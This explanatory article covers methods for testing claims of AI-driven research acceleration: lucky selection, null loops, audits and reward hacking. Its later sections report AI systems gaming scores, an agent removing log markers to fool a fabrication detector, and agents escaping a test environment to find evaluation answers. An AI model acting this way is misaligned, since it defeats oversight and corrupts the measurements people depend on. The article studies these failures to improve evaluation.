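# How to test claims that AI systems are speeding up their own research

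## What it means for AI to speed up its own research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems by finding ideas, writing code, gathering data, running experiments, and training and evaluating models. Companies such as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, now hand a growing share of this work to their own systems. In its November 2026 *Technical primer*, the AI Security Institute, Britain's state body for testing advanced AI, says that AI systems can take on more of the research as they improve, and that their work may in turn produce still better systems.

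The usual name for such a loop is recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for different things. The AI Security Institute applies it to full automation, with no human intervention needed. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies count any feedback from AI on the improvement of models. By that looser standard, the loop has existed for years, since John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. The definition that is useful for testing falls between these two: a loop in which an AI system's improvements help it or its successor make further improvements, whether or not people still take part.

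### The research cycle

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. The report found no widely accepted description of what AI R&D consists of, but it roughly divides the work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate limited computing power. Engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and build datasets. AI systems have taken on more of the engineering than the science.

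A project starts with an idea, such as that a model would learn more from the same data in a different order. Deciding which ideas to pursue is still mostly a human job. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people at OpenAI set the research priorities. High-level planning is a minimal share of the work they give to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor.

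The next step is writing the code, and AI does most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Agents also launch, monitor and fix experiments. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tried one setting after another and traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. Longer tasks still often need people. Kahn reported that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

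Someone then has to interpret the results and decide what to try next. Anthropic tested its models on this skill using 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. The models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, made the better suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So the models can often correct a mistake but seldom improve on a good decision, at least as judged by Claude.

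Ideas that survive go into a large training run, which produces the new model. Evaluators then measure what it can do, often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. AI systems help with both stages. Toner and colleagues report that one company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. Developers also have models grade other models' answers on a massive scale. According to OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

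### Four claims that sound alike

Statements about AI speeding up its own research tend to conflate four claims. Automation means that AI systems do more of the work. Uplift is the ratio of what a researcher produces with AI to what they produce without it. Acceleration means that AI progress is faster than an earlier trend. Recursive self-improvement means that this progress helps produce further AI progress.

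In an imaginary laboratory, each project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code and six spent running experiments, reading results and making decisions. Agents then start writing nearly all the code, but the engineers need four weeks to check and repair it. Automation is high, but projects take as long as before, so there is no uplift. Later the agents become more reliable, and the coding stage shrinks from four weeks to two working days. A project now takes 6.4 weeks, so a researcher finishes about 1.6 times as many in a year.

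Coding ten times faster makes the whole only 1.6 times faster because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Under Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at 0.4, even instant coding would make the whole no more than 1.7 times faster. Anthropic has seen this effect in practice, with human review of code becoming a new bottleneck as Claude produced more of it.

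Uplift does not necessarily bring better models sooner. The laboratory's additional projects may test ideas that its researchers would once have dropped as unpromising, and its chips may allow only one large training run a year. The next model then arrives no sooner and is barely better for the extra work. Acceleration can also happen without a self-feeding loop. Suppose the laboratory's models begin to improve twice as fast. The laboratory may have bought more chips. AI may instead have caused the speed-up but produced a model that is better at answering legal questions and no better at research than the model before it, so the next generation comes at the same doubled pace. The loop feeds itself only if the new model is better at research and its successor benefits from that.

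Progress could accelerate substantially before automation is complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May and objected that the company's argument had missed this possibility (METR, 2026).

Even definitions of "AI R&D automation" blur the distinction between delegating research and speeding it up. The AI Security Institute uses the term for the delegation of research work, which may or may not speed anything up. Toner and colleagues use it for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. A reader who applies a figure based on one definition to the other is assuming that delegation and acceleration go together, which still has to be shown.

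### From I. J. Good to the statements of 2026

In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his claim that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, later wrote of a "seed AI", a system just capable enough to start the process. Good assumed a machine already better than people at everything, but the developers' statements of 2026 concern systems that are better at some parts of the work and worse at others, so the statements need to be tested separately for each part.

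Anthropic claims that AI is already speeding up the development of AI. It also says that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system autonomously designs and develops its own successor, has not arrived and is not inevitable, and that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals. In September 2026 the company added that Claude "leads" 26% of its model R&D. According to ABC News, the company means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision, which makes the 26% figure a claim about automation.

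OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with systems that follow human intentions, and it does not consider a rapid version necessarily desirable. Kahn opened by reporting that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day that its researchers work, but OpenAI's own figure was 3.1 agent-workdays of *effort*. 龙玥's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese-language account, explains that the figure compares the agents' running time with human working time. It therefore does not measure output, since an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful.

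Evidence of actual acceleration comes mainly from a later study of Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. The limit to well specified tasks matters because choosing what to specify is the part of research that people still do.

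### Harnesses, held-out tasks and reward hacking

One of Anthropic's benchmarks illustrates the vocabulary of these tests. With every model it releases, Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as gains in real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

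A model cannot do such a task by itself. It needs a harness, the code around it that controls its tools, memory, search and checking. In this case, the harness lets the model edit the program, run it, time it and keep track of earlier attempts. A better harness can raise the score even if the model stays the same. This is one reason Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is.

If engineers try fifty harnesses on this one task and keep the one with the fastest result, that harness may be better in general, or it may only suit this program. To find out, they need to test it on held-out tasks, tasks that played no part in any choice, including when to stop training and which settings to keep.

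Reward hacking is raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In the speed test, a model would be reward hacking if it wrote a program that detected the correctness checks and returned the answers needed to pass them without doing the training. The test would record an enormous speedup even though the program was worthless.

### What a real loop needs

For AI to speed up its own research in a lasting way, the gain has to be real, not a lucky pick among many attempts or a hacked score. It also has to transfer to settings other than the one that produced it. A gain can be real and still not transfer. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains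 on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, which are the ones that a self-improvement loop would have to improve.

The gain must then carry over to the next system as skill in research. An agent that rewrites its own harness to fix software bugs faster has become better at fixing bugs. If the new harness does not also help it find further improvements, the loop stops after one round. Salvaggio raises a more general doubt. Training models by rewarding answers that a program can check has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, but those gains do not show that models are getting better at the other abilities self-improvement requires, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting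 again. Anthropic answers that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude excels at this. The company adds that research judgement may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. The two sides disagree about how much progress depends on judgement, which coding scores cannot settle.

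People must also be able to rely on the output, because if they have to check everything, research can move only as fast as they can check it. Skipping the checks risks passing errors into the next model. Automated review can catch some of these errors. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that a Claude reviewer reading every change to the company's code would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents.

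Finally, the speedup from AI has to outweigh the slowdown from rising difficulty and limited computing power. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop and makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next equal step in ability requires twice as much work, it will take sixteen months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping at every stage. If it requires only 1.2 times as much work, it will take 9.6 months. In general, if the work grows by a factor *d* and the speed of research by a factor *s*, the time for each generation is multiplied by *d*/*s*, so progress speeds up only while *s* is larger than *d*. A shortage of chips limits *s*, because a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic acknowledges that chip fabrication or the electricity grid, rather than intelligence, could turn out to be the constraint, though it doesn't think a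 stall is likely.

### Why forecasters and governments need to know

Forecasters who mistake automation for a self-reinforcing loop will expect far too much too soon, while those who expect no acceleration until research is fully automated may notice it late. Acceleration matters to governments because it affects how much time they have to respond. The AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could hasten capabilities that help attackers as well as defenders, such as those for cyberattacks or the misuse of biology, and could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It adds that as AI systems do more of the research, each generation shapes the next more. This influence would be a concern even if automation didn't speed up progress.

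Toner and colleagues report that the experts with strong views at the Georgetown workshop fell into two groups. Some expected rapid progress to high degrees of automation, while others expected a slower rise and an early plateau. New data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works. Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation. A large acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible signs.

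Outsiders rely largely on what the companies choose to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures: how much of AI R&D the AI systems perform, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. These are useful, but none measures how fast the models are improving. Anthropic did let METR examine that question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

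## State the claim exactly and rule out lucky selection

Researchers who report recursive self-improvement usually show a score that rises as a system is changed over many rounds. Readers could take this to mean that the final system is better than the first, that another run would also improve the score, or that the system has become better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five such claims and sets out the evidence each one needs.

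### Five claims about a loop

The development score is the score a loop uses to decide which changes to keep. An audit evaluates the result on held-out tasks and plays no part in those decisions. Its grader must not share the mistakes of the loop's grader, or both will reward the same faults. The improver is the part of the loop that proposes changes.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
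|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system does better than the initial one | An audit of both systems with the same evaluation budget | A higher development score; a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | An audit at each round, on one fixed set of tasks | Development scores for each round; a single audit at the end |
| Repeatability | The loop produces a gain when someone runs it again | Two or more audited reruns of the full loop from the same start, with the variation between them | Repeated tests of one finished system |
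| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test: both improvers start from the same system with the same budget, and an audit compares their successors | A better final product; a longer run; the mere ability to edit the improver |
| Compounding | The gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost | Development scores that rise faster and faster; a few successful rounds |

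A study can have good evidence for one of these claims and none for another. A loop may produce a gain every time it is run without improving at every round, and a later improver may beat an earlier one even though the run that produced it made little progress. A loop whose improver never changes can deliver a better product, accumulate gains and do so repeatedly, and many useful systems work this way. Only a better improver and compounding are specific to recursion. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) agree in their survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that a system can keep producing better agents with a fixed update strategy.

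A rising curve doesn't show whether the improver got better, because the system and its improver change together. The curve may steepen only because the newer system is easier to improve.

Matching a published result to one of the five claims often narrows the conclusion it supports. Anthropic found that newer Claude models speed up a piece of training code far more than older ones did. This is evidence of a better product on that task, but it doesn't show whether those models build better successors.

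### What the same budget would have bought

A loop that tries a hundred changes uses a lot of computing power, and some of its gain may come from that computing power alone. Suppose a loop costs $10,000 and raises a coding agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. Engineers could instead spend the $10,000 on letting the original agent attempt each task many times and keeping the best answer. If that raises the success rate to 59%, the loop has contributed one percentage point. A budget-matched comparison measures the loop against such an alternative, which could also be a fixed improver that makes the same number of proposals or a larger search by the initial system.

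Researchers need to state which budget they matched. Two methods that make the same number of proposals may differ widely in the text their models process, the training compute they use and the time they take. The right budget to match depends on the question. Two finished systems should get the same resources for each task, while two ways of improving a system should get the same resources for the search. Whether a loop was worth running depends on everything that went into it, including failed candidates and human work. The human work can be substantial. In a robotics project that Chen and colleagues examined, people repaired the harness about twice for every skill change that the loop accepted.

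### How often studies report the evidence

Chen and colleagues also counted how many studies report the evidence their claims need. They searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. The search returned 173 records, 106 of them posted since 1 September. The team removed surveys, position papers, pure theory and other records without a tested loop, which left 114 studies. The figures below cover the 90 of these that call their own loop or system recursive self-improvement.

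Nearly all the studies test the final system in some way beyond the development tasks, but only 60% do so on fully held-out tasks. Another 14 use their test tasks to make choices, such as which saved version of the system to report. Five use held-out tasks for only part of the headline result, and eight do not report how the test tasks relate to the loop.

Evidence about the process is scarcer. Of the 45 studies that claim accumulating gains, 27 audit across rounds. Only 22% of the 90 studies audit two or more full reruns, and 73% either report a single run or do not give the number of runs. Budget-matched comparisons appear in 37% of the studies.

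The gap is widest for claims of a better improver. Of the 26 studies that make this claim, 23 report a comparison, and the proposed process comes out ahead in 22. But only four isolate the improver by running an earlier and a later one from identical starting systems on a matched budget. Seven others compare a run in which the improver evolves with one in which it stays frozen. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not whether the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same start, because the two runs pass through different systems along the way.

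These percentages carry a substantial error rate. A language-model assistant read every paper and proposed the codes, and for most studies no person checked them one by one. For a random sample of 30 studies, a human coded the same items without seeing the assistant's answers, and the two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader, who didn't know which answer came from whom, sided with the human on 174 of those, so the assistant had been wrong on about 19% of the codes. The team clarified its rules and recoded the affected items in all the studies, but nobody has measured the error rate of the new codes on a fresh sample.

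The remaining errors probably make the studies look better than they are. Of the 22 studies in the sample that call their own loop recursive self-improvement, 45% tested on unused tasks and 14% audited reruns, according to the settled codes. The true shares may therefore be lower than 60% and 22%, though audited reruns are less common than tests on unused tasks by either count. The finding on improvers is more reliable because a person coded all the relevant comparisons separately.

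In 55% of the 22 hand-coded studies, the title, abstract or introduction described a broader setting than the experiments covered, compared with 30% in the full census. HELIX, for example, claims in its title that a model and its harness evolve together, but acknowledges in its limitations section that the researchers did not train an updated model. Not every such gap is an overclaim, because the count includes statements of motivation. But a reader who takes the claim from the abstract will often get one that the experiments did not test.

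All these counts describe what papers report. A study that omits a control may still have found a real gain, and the counts exclude work that does not use the phrase.

### A loop in which nothing improves

A loop that keeps the best of many noisy scores will appear to make progress even if it makes none. Chen and colleagues show this with a null loop, an imaginary loop in which every proposal is exactly as good as the initial system. The loop scores the initial system, then scores *N* proposals one after another and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. The scores differ only because of noise, such as the random choices a model makes during a task.

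The first proposal has an even chance of beating the initial system. The loop accepts the next one only if it has the highest of three scores, and as luck alone separates the three, the chance is one in three. Proposal number *k* has to come top of *k* + 1 scores, so its chance is 1/(*k* + 1). Adding up the chances gives the expected number of acceptances:

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

The sum is 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. It never stops growing, though it grows ever more slowly, so a long run will almost always produce a few "improvements".

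The final score is the highest of *N* + 1 draws, which produces a false gain. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average false gain is σ times the expected maximum of *N* + 1 draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, that maximum is 2.51, so if σ is two points, 99 useless proposals would produce an average gain of about five points. An audit removes this gain because its noise did not affect which system the loop kept.

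Real loops differ from this model in two ways. First, their proposals are usually tested on the same tasks, so they share some error, which cancels out when the loop compares two scores. If the errors were perfectly correlated, a null loop would accept no proposals. Second, real improvers use earlier scores to make new proposals, which can fit later proposals to the quirks of the test tasks. The null loop's figures are therefore a point of comparison, not upper or lower limits.

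Developers have seen this effect in practice. Athanor's developers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates from their agent system, which researches how to refine models after their main training. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. MedForge-RSI's developers, whose system detects faked medical images, found that the best result from a single run often failed to replicate with other random seeds. However, heavy reuse of test data does not always do much damage. Chen and colleagues cite research on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and on Kaggle competitions that found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

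### The selection trace of AIDE²

AIDE², built by Weco, is an agent that rewrites its own code. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe its two loops in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a measure of how well it performs, then edits the program repeatedly to raise that measure, seeing a public score after each edit. Once it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the model and running the programs, it submits one solution. Weco scores this solution on private data the agent has never seen. The agent attempts each task several times, and its grade is its average private score over all the tasks. The tasks involve machine learning, puzzles like those in programming contests, and the harnesses of other agents.

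In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions of the research agent and proposes a rewrite of the best one. If the rewrite earns a higher grade, it becomes the version to edit next. The outer loop used Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner loop used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, and neither model changed. The outer agent, a production system that Weco's staff had developed over two years, also stayed fixed, so the main run could not show that the agent making the improvements got better at it. Weco tested that separately with a swap test, which was inconclusive.

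The design prevents two kinds of false gain. A rewrite cannot win by using more resources, because the budget is fixed, and the inner agent cannot tune its solutions to the private grading data, because it never sees that data. The second safeguard mattered, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best on the public score but fell short on the private one. However, the outer loop uses the private grades to choose between agents, so those grades are its development score and are as open to lucky selection as any other.

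Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues call the main run "a sustained trend of improvements". They also warn that noise compounds across the two loops and that a single false acceptance can derail the rest of the search.

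Neither paper compares this record with a null loop. The comparison here applies Chen and colleagues' formula to Weco's published numbers. Like the null loop, the outer loop keeps whichever agent has the highest grade so far. With 99 useless proposals, a null loop would accept 4.2 on average, and about 11% of such loops would accept seven or more. If Weco's other two runs were equally long, three null loops would accept a total of 12.6 on average, compared with 13 in the three real runs.

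Luck could also explain the rise of 0.075 if the grades are noisy enough. A standard deviation of about 0.03 per grade (0.075 divided by 2.51) would produce the whole rise without any real improvement. Srikanth and colleagues do not give the size of the noise, but they describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. When they tested four agents on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions with a similar scale from 0 to 1, the standard errors were between 0.005 and 0.011. Those errors are for averages over 22 tasks with three attempts each, so the grades may be more or less precise. If the standard deviation were 0.01, luck would account for 0.025, or a third of the rise.

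The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that Weco graded every proposal, but proposals with bugs received no grade, which lowers *N*. If half the proposals had bugs, a null loop would accept 3.5 on average and seven or more only about 5% of the time, and the noise would have to be 0.033 to produce the rise. Some of the rejected rewrites also scored so far below the best agent that they were probably worse, and so unlikely to be accepted by luck.

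The timing of the acceptances fits luck less well. In a null loop, most acceptances come early, and only about one would be expected in the last 66 proposals. AIDE² accepted four of those proposals. This suggests that some of the rewrites were real improvements, although seven acceptances in total are too few for a firm conclusion. The trace isn't enough to tell which rewrites helped or how much of the rise they explain.

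The case for AIDE² therefore depends on its audits. In Weco's audits, the gains carried over to benchmarks outside the loop, and the later agents cheated less often on a further set of tasks. In their census, Chen and colleagues credit AIDE² with a test on unused tasks and a budget-matched comparison, but not with audited reruns or a null control.

### How to rule out luck

The most direct remedy is to seal a set of tasks before the loop starts. The researchers use the set once, on a system they chose by other means. If they dislike the result and go back for a different version, the sealed tasks have become part of the selection, and each further test gives them another chance to pick a lucky score. A properly sealed test is enough to show that the product is better, provided the grader is sound.

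Researchers can measure the luck with a null control. They repeat the loop with the same number of proposals, but shuffle the feedback or feed in changes that cannot help, and measure how large a gain still appears. Only 19% of the 90 studies include such a control. For a system like AIDE², researchers could run a check that takes less compute by grading the unchanged starting agent ten or twenty times. The spread of those grades estimates the noise and would show whether 0.03 is realistic.

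Full reruns address a different kind of luck, where one run happens to find a good line of development that most runs would miss. Two runs can show that a gain can happen twice, but they provide little evidence of how often it will. Chen and colleagues want researchers to state what they are estimating, such as the average gain or the probability of any gain, and to audit the outcome of every run. This is hard to do when a run takes eight days, and researchers who can't do it can limit their claim to the one run they have.

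*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) changes the acceptance rule instead. A self-improvement loop can accept a lucky candidate because it picks the best of several in a round and because it tests over many rounds. Standard statistical corrections handle both problems by counting the tests, but they assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidates. The loop violates that assumption because each new candidate builds on the results of earlier ones on the same tasks.

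Under the REUSE rule, the improver learns which candidate the loop accepted, if any, but receives no scores and no results for individual tasks. Information about the test tasks can then reach it only through the history of past decisions. The number of possible histories at any round is limited, so the rule can correct for all of them.

With pass/fail tasks, REUSE looks only at those on which the candidate and the current system get different results. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of these on average. If it wins 60 out of 100, the probability of doing so well by chance is just under 3%. An ordinary test would accept that, but REUSE demands far more. In round *t*, after *p* earlier acceptances and with *K* candidates per round, it allows each comparison an error probability of only

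δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

Here α is the risk of error the researchers accept for the whole run, and C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to spread *p* acceptances over the earlier rounds. These probabilities sum to at most α over every round, history and candidate. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the loop accepts is a real improvement on the kind of task the test set represents.

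With eight candidates per round, the allowance δ shrinks from 0.0016 in the first round to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100, after three acceptances. The improvement a candidate needs grows much more slowly. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest gain the rule reliably detects is √(2*d* ln(2/δ)/*n*), where *n* is the number of test tasks and *d* is the share on which the two systems differ. With 2,000 tasks and systems that differ on one in ten, this gain rises from about 2.7 percentage points in the first round to 6.0 in round 100.

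They tried the rule on a program that classifies types of forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and each method ran 30 times. They then checked which accepted changes had helped, using a separate set of 50,000 examples that no method had access to. The results below are for a test set of 2,000 examples.

| Acceptance rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final real gain (points) | Overstatement of the gain (points) |
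|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate of each round if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Elite, a search over a population of versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Split the error budget evenly over all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

False acceptances made up 20.7% of the total for Elite, the worst of the methods, and 0% for REUSE. The simplest rule still made 71 false acceptances with a larger test set of 10,000 examples. REUSE did better than an even split of the error budget, apparently in part because it allows more risk in the early rounds, when large gains are easiest to find.

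Yet the simplest rule ended with as good a program as REUSE, and its score overstated the final gain by less than half a point. The false acceptances did little harm because the real gains were large compared with the noise. They matter more when someone counts accepted changes as evidence of progress, or when a loop's gains may be no larger than its noise.

Sun and colleagues have tested REUSE only on this one classification problem, where checking a candidate is cheap. Agent benchmarks often have few tasks, and each attempt can cost several dollars. If half of δ goes to the acceptance test and the rest to estimating the size of the gain, a loop with eight candidates per round and ten pass/fail tasks could never accept anything, because the probability of winning all ten by chance is about 0.001, which is too high to pass the test. To use REUSE, Weco would also have to hide the grades from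 its outer agent, which now learns from them. The guarantee covers only the score, so if the grader rewards a trick, REUSE will certify it as an improvement.

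## Tell real improvement from reward hacking

Repeating a measurement can rule out luck, but not reward hacking. A program that exploits a flaw in a speed test will do so again with new random seeds and in a full rerun of the loop. To find out whether a gain is real, researchers have to compare the score with the goal it is meant to measure, such as faster training or a correct answer.

### Why a loop finds the gap

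Every score leaves something out. A speed test times one piece of code on one input, and a language model that grades reports may reward length as well as accuracy. Chen and colleagues write a candidate's development score as its true value plus noise and a bias that favours the same features every time. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate therefore selects for the grader's bias as well as for true value.

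Suppose the true value of proposals has a standard deviation of four points, and the grader's bias varies independently with a standard deviation of three. If both are normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of five. The highest-scoring of ten proposals will average 7.7 points above the mean, of which 4.9 are real and 2.8 are bias. The highest-scoring of 1,000 will average 16.2 points above it, of which 10.4 are real and 5.8 are bias. The longer search finds a better system on average, but the score also overstates that system's value by about twice as much.

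Rare but large hacks make long searches even riskier. If one proposal in 500 exploits a flaw worth 50 points, a run of ten proposals has a 2% chance of containing such a hack, and a run of 1,000 has an 86% chance. No legitimate proposal can match that score, so the loop keeps the hack and builds on it.

An improver that learns from earlier scores will also exploit a flaw in the test again if doing so raised its score. Real gains get harder to find as a program approaches its limits, while the flaw stays just as easy to exploit. Srikanth and colleagues cite research on coding agents in which the gap between visible scores and hidden outcomes widened on longer and more complex tasks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) calls this a central failure mode of loops that optimise code, and notes that performance on the true objective can get worse while the proxy score improves.

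### Two cases from 2025

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, the small programs that perform single operations on a graphics processor (GPU). Sakana checked each kernel's output and timed it against the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users ran the published kernels and found that one with a listed speedup of about 150 times was about three times slower than the standard code. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels bypass the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged the error and began tightening its tests.

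The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana and academic researchers presented in May 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. Its main score was the share of programming tasks it solved, but its best-known hack came from a side experiment. The agent sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a test it had never run. To reduce this, the researchers scored versions of the agent with a detector that used markers in the logs to tell real tool output from invented output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which kept the detector from finding invented output but didn't fix the underlying problem. According to Intelligibberish's *The Bootstrap Problem*, the agent had been explicitly told not to do this, and the researchers caught it through the version history.

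In both cases, the only warning sign in the score was that it was suspiciously good. People found the errors by running the product or by reading the changes made to it.

### Hide the scoring data

An agent that can read the answers can get a high score without doing the research. AIDE², Weco's self-rewriting agent, guards against this with its private grades. Anthropic was stricter with the agents that worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It removed all the labels (the correct answers) from their working environment. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned only the share of the performance gap they had closed.

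The agents still found ways to hack the score. Anthropic made this worse by allowing unlimited submissions, since every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A cap suppressed the hacks only when it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. On the mathematics and coding tasks, the agents found various ways to do well without using either the weak supervisor or the strong model's own abilities, which were the focus of the project. Anthropic therefore ran the search on a set of human preferences between chat answers, which was harder to hack, and used mathematics and coding only to test whether the resulting ideas generalised.

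Hidden data also has to be out of the AI system's reach. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports the incident.

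Keeping a test completely secret does not help if it measures the wrong thing. A kernel that is fast only when it runs alone will still do well on a hidden speed test that also runs it alone.

### Put the result to its real use

The most direct check is to use the product for its actual purpose and see how much of the gain remains. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics study in which the accepted skill changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task.

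Weco applied this check to AIDE² with GPU kernels, which the loop had not used. The tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write faster replacements for pieces of PyTorch code. Each agent had 20 steps to improve a kernel and saw only an isolated test, which ran the kernel on a fixed input, checked its output and timed it. Weco then inserted the finished kernels into the training code of the language model GPT-2 and two types of image model. This gave 38 cases, each pairing a kernel with a network that could use it. Weco averaged the speedups in each case over three runs.

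A case counts as reward hacking if the kernel is more than 2% faster in isolation and then either loses over half of that speedup in training or crashes. A kernel that runs 3 times faster in isolation but only 1.2 times faster in training would count, even if it didn't trick the test and merely suited the test's input better than the real one. The hacking rate may therefore include kernels that didn't cheat. The rule also excludes kernels with no speedup in isolation, so an agent that never made anything faster would have a hacking rate of zero. A low rate is a good sign only if the kernels are also faster in training.

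The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, the final one. It was also 39% for the agent that Weco's staff built by hand. Weco's first account of the project, in July 2026, gave different figures. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), which summarises that account, gives 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final one and 42% for the human-built one. The two sets are easier to compare when the percentages are converted to whole cases.

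| Agent | July account | Cases out of 38 | Later paper | Cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 63% | 24 | 55% | 21 |
| Version 47 | not given | – | 39% | 15 |
| Version 85 (final) | 34% | 13 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 42% | 16 | 39% | 15 |

All three July percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 38, so Weco may have scored the same cases again, with new runs or a slightly different rule. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and Srikanth and colleagues do not explain the change.

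In the later figures, the fall from 21 cases to 12 is fairly good evidence of an improvement. The standard error of the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each over *n* cases, is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The standard error here is about 11 percentage points, so the fall of 24 points is slightly more than two standard errors. If the two agents were equally prone to hacking, a difference that large would turn up about 3% of the time. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three cases, or 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The starting agent's count also moved by three cases between July and the later paper.

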